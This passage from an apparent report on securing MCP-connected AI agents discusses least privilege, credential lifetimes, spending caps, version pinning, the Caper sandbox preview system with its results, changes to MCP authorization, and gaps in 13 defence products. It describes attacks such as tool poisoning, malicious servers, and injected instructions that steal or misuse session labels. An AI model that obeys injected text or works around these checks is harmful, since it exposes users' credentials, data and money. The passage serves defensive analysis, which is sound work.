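Least privilege helps whatever the cause of a bad tool call, and it doesn't depend on how well the model behaves. If Lemkin's agent had held a database key without the right to delete, the database would have rejected the command, whether it came from a mistake, an attacker or Lemkin himself. But somebody has to predict what the agent will need. Narrow permissions make it fail at tasks nobody foresaw, which gives users a good reason to grant too much at the start.

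Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a copied token, since a token that expires after an hour is much less useful than a key that works until someone cancels it. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, also advises developers to fetch credentials when a call needs them instead of keeping them in a running program's memory, where nobody can easily revoke them. Neither measure stops a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its own valid token.

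A spending cap makes the worst case predictable. If the printing firm let its assistant pay up to £2,000 a day and checked its account every third day, a fraud could cost about £6,000 before anyone noticed. The assistant could pay Harrow Paper's invoice for £1,840, but one for £2,500 would need a person's approval. The cap would not stop a fraudulent invoice for £1,900.

Version pinning keeps a program on a version of a tool that somebody has checked. It would have protected anyone who had pinned `postmark-mcp` to one of its first 15 versions, but not someone who installed it a day after the bad release and pinned that version. Pinning also holds back security fixes. Users can't pin a remote server's code, because it runs on someone else's machine. A gateway can pin the tool's definition and raise an alarm if the description changes, but it would miss a server that began copying emails without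 changing the description.

### Previews and undo

Software can run a command on a copy and observe its effects instead of guessing them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command in a sealed environment and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A reviewing model receives a short report of these effects along with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

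The advantage is clearest when the text of a command doesn't show what it will do. `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but the project's settings determine what it deletes, and in one example that included the source code. A reviewer who reads only the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two sets of tasks:

| Share of tasks that ended in harm | Caper | Six other systems |
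|---|---|---|
| 682 development tasks with a hidden danger | 6.7% | 14.8% to 21.2% |
| 102 tasks with the harm concealed inside a tool | 7.8% | 35.3% to 94.1% |

Caper also blocked only 1% of harmless tasks that looked identical to the dangerous ones. The researchers designed the second set around the weakness that Caper addresses, so the larger gap on that set isn't a fair measure of everyday benefit. They ran each task only once per system. Their version of Claude Code's auto mode used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so they didn't test the product Anthropic ships.

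Undo works only inside the sealed environment. Caper can restore a deleted folder, but it can't recall an email or a payment, so it cuts off the network while it tests a command. That suits programming, where most of the work happens in files. For the printing firm, the nearest equivalent would be an outbox that holds each message for ten minutes. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests the easier step of having permission prompts show whether an action can be undone, so that users can focus on the ones that can't.

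### What MCP's authorization rules enforce

The first version of MCP had no rules on authorization. Dhamsania traces how each later version added some:

| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; each developer decides |
| March 2025 | A login procedure based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | A client must name the server for which it wants a token |
| November 2025 | A new way for applications to identify themselves, alongside dynamic registration |
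| July 2026 | Clients must check which login service answered; dynamic registration is on its way out |

The June 2025 rule stops a malicious server from obtaining a token meant for another service. The July 2026 check addresses a related attack, in which a client that uses several login services is tricked into sending one service's approval code to another. The client must now confirm where the code came from before using it. Clients must also keep the credentials from each login service separate.

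The move away from dynamic registration looks justified, given how often Zhou and colleagues found flaws in it. But the old method is still supported for compatibility, and a better specification doesn't fix servers that nobody updates. Under the protocol, developers also still decide whether to require a login, how broad a permission should be, how long a token lasts and whether a person must approve a call.

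The Model Context Protocol's maintainers say the July version improves security as well as scalability. Their release announcement cites the headers that gateways can check and requests for the user's confirmation in the middle of a call, which no longer need an open connection. The database company Supabase plans to use these requests before running a query that would delete data. Because the prompt comes from the program that has the details of what the query will affect, it could be more informative than one written by the host.

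Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the same changes move enforcement from the protocol to developers and users' machines. Without sessions, a server has to check every request from scratch. The labels that replaced sessions are plain text in the conversation, where an attacker could use an injected instruction to read or replace one. Servers can also supply small interactive pages for the host to display. These may contain a malicious script, although the host isolates them.

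Kale overstates the danger by treating a stolen label as a valid credential. A server that follows the specification's advice and checks who is using a label will reject a stranger. The danger is real on servers that have no login or skip the check. The check also can't catch cases where hostile text leads a user's own agent to use the wrong one of her labels, because she has a right to both.

Both sides agree more than their tone suggests. The new version has better parts for careful developers to build with, but it also adds more things that careless developers can forget.

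### Gaps between the layers

Companies can also buy or download products that add protection to MCP. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) listed 49 kinds of attack, assigned each to the part of the system best placed to stop it, and judged which of 13 products could help.

| Where the defence belongs | Kinds of attack | Most that any one product covers |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 9 | 44% |
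| The host application | 13 | 38% |
| The client software | 11 | 36% |
| The server | 6 | 50% |
| The network connection | 4 | 50% |
| The registry and supply chain | 6 | 100% |

Protection is best where tools are easy to inspect before use. A product can compare a tool's description or package with a trusted copy, and one product covers all six attacks on the registry. The host is harder to protect, even though it is the last place where software with access to the whole conversation can stop a call. Ten of the 13 products cover none of the attacks on the network connection, perhaps partly because ordinary web encryption already protects against eavesdropping.

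Rostamzadeh and colleagues judged whether each product was in a position to detect or limit an attack but didn't run any attacks, so these percentages aren't success rates. A product that "covers" tool poisoning may still miss most poisoned tools. However, a company that combines several products could cover more than any one of them does. The count also leaves out protection that developers build into their own hosts. Claude Code, with its reviewer and its filter, may be better defended than the 38% suggests, while the fifth of MCP applications with neither an allow list nor an approval step may have no defence at that layer.
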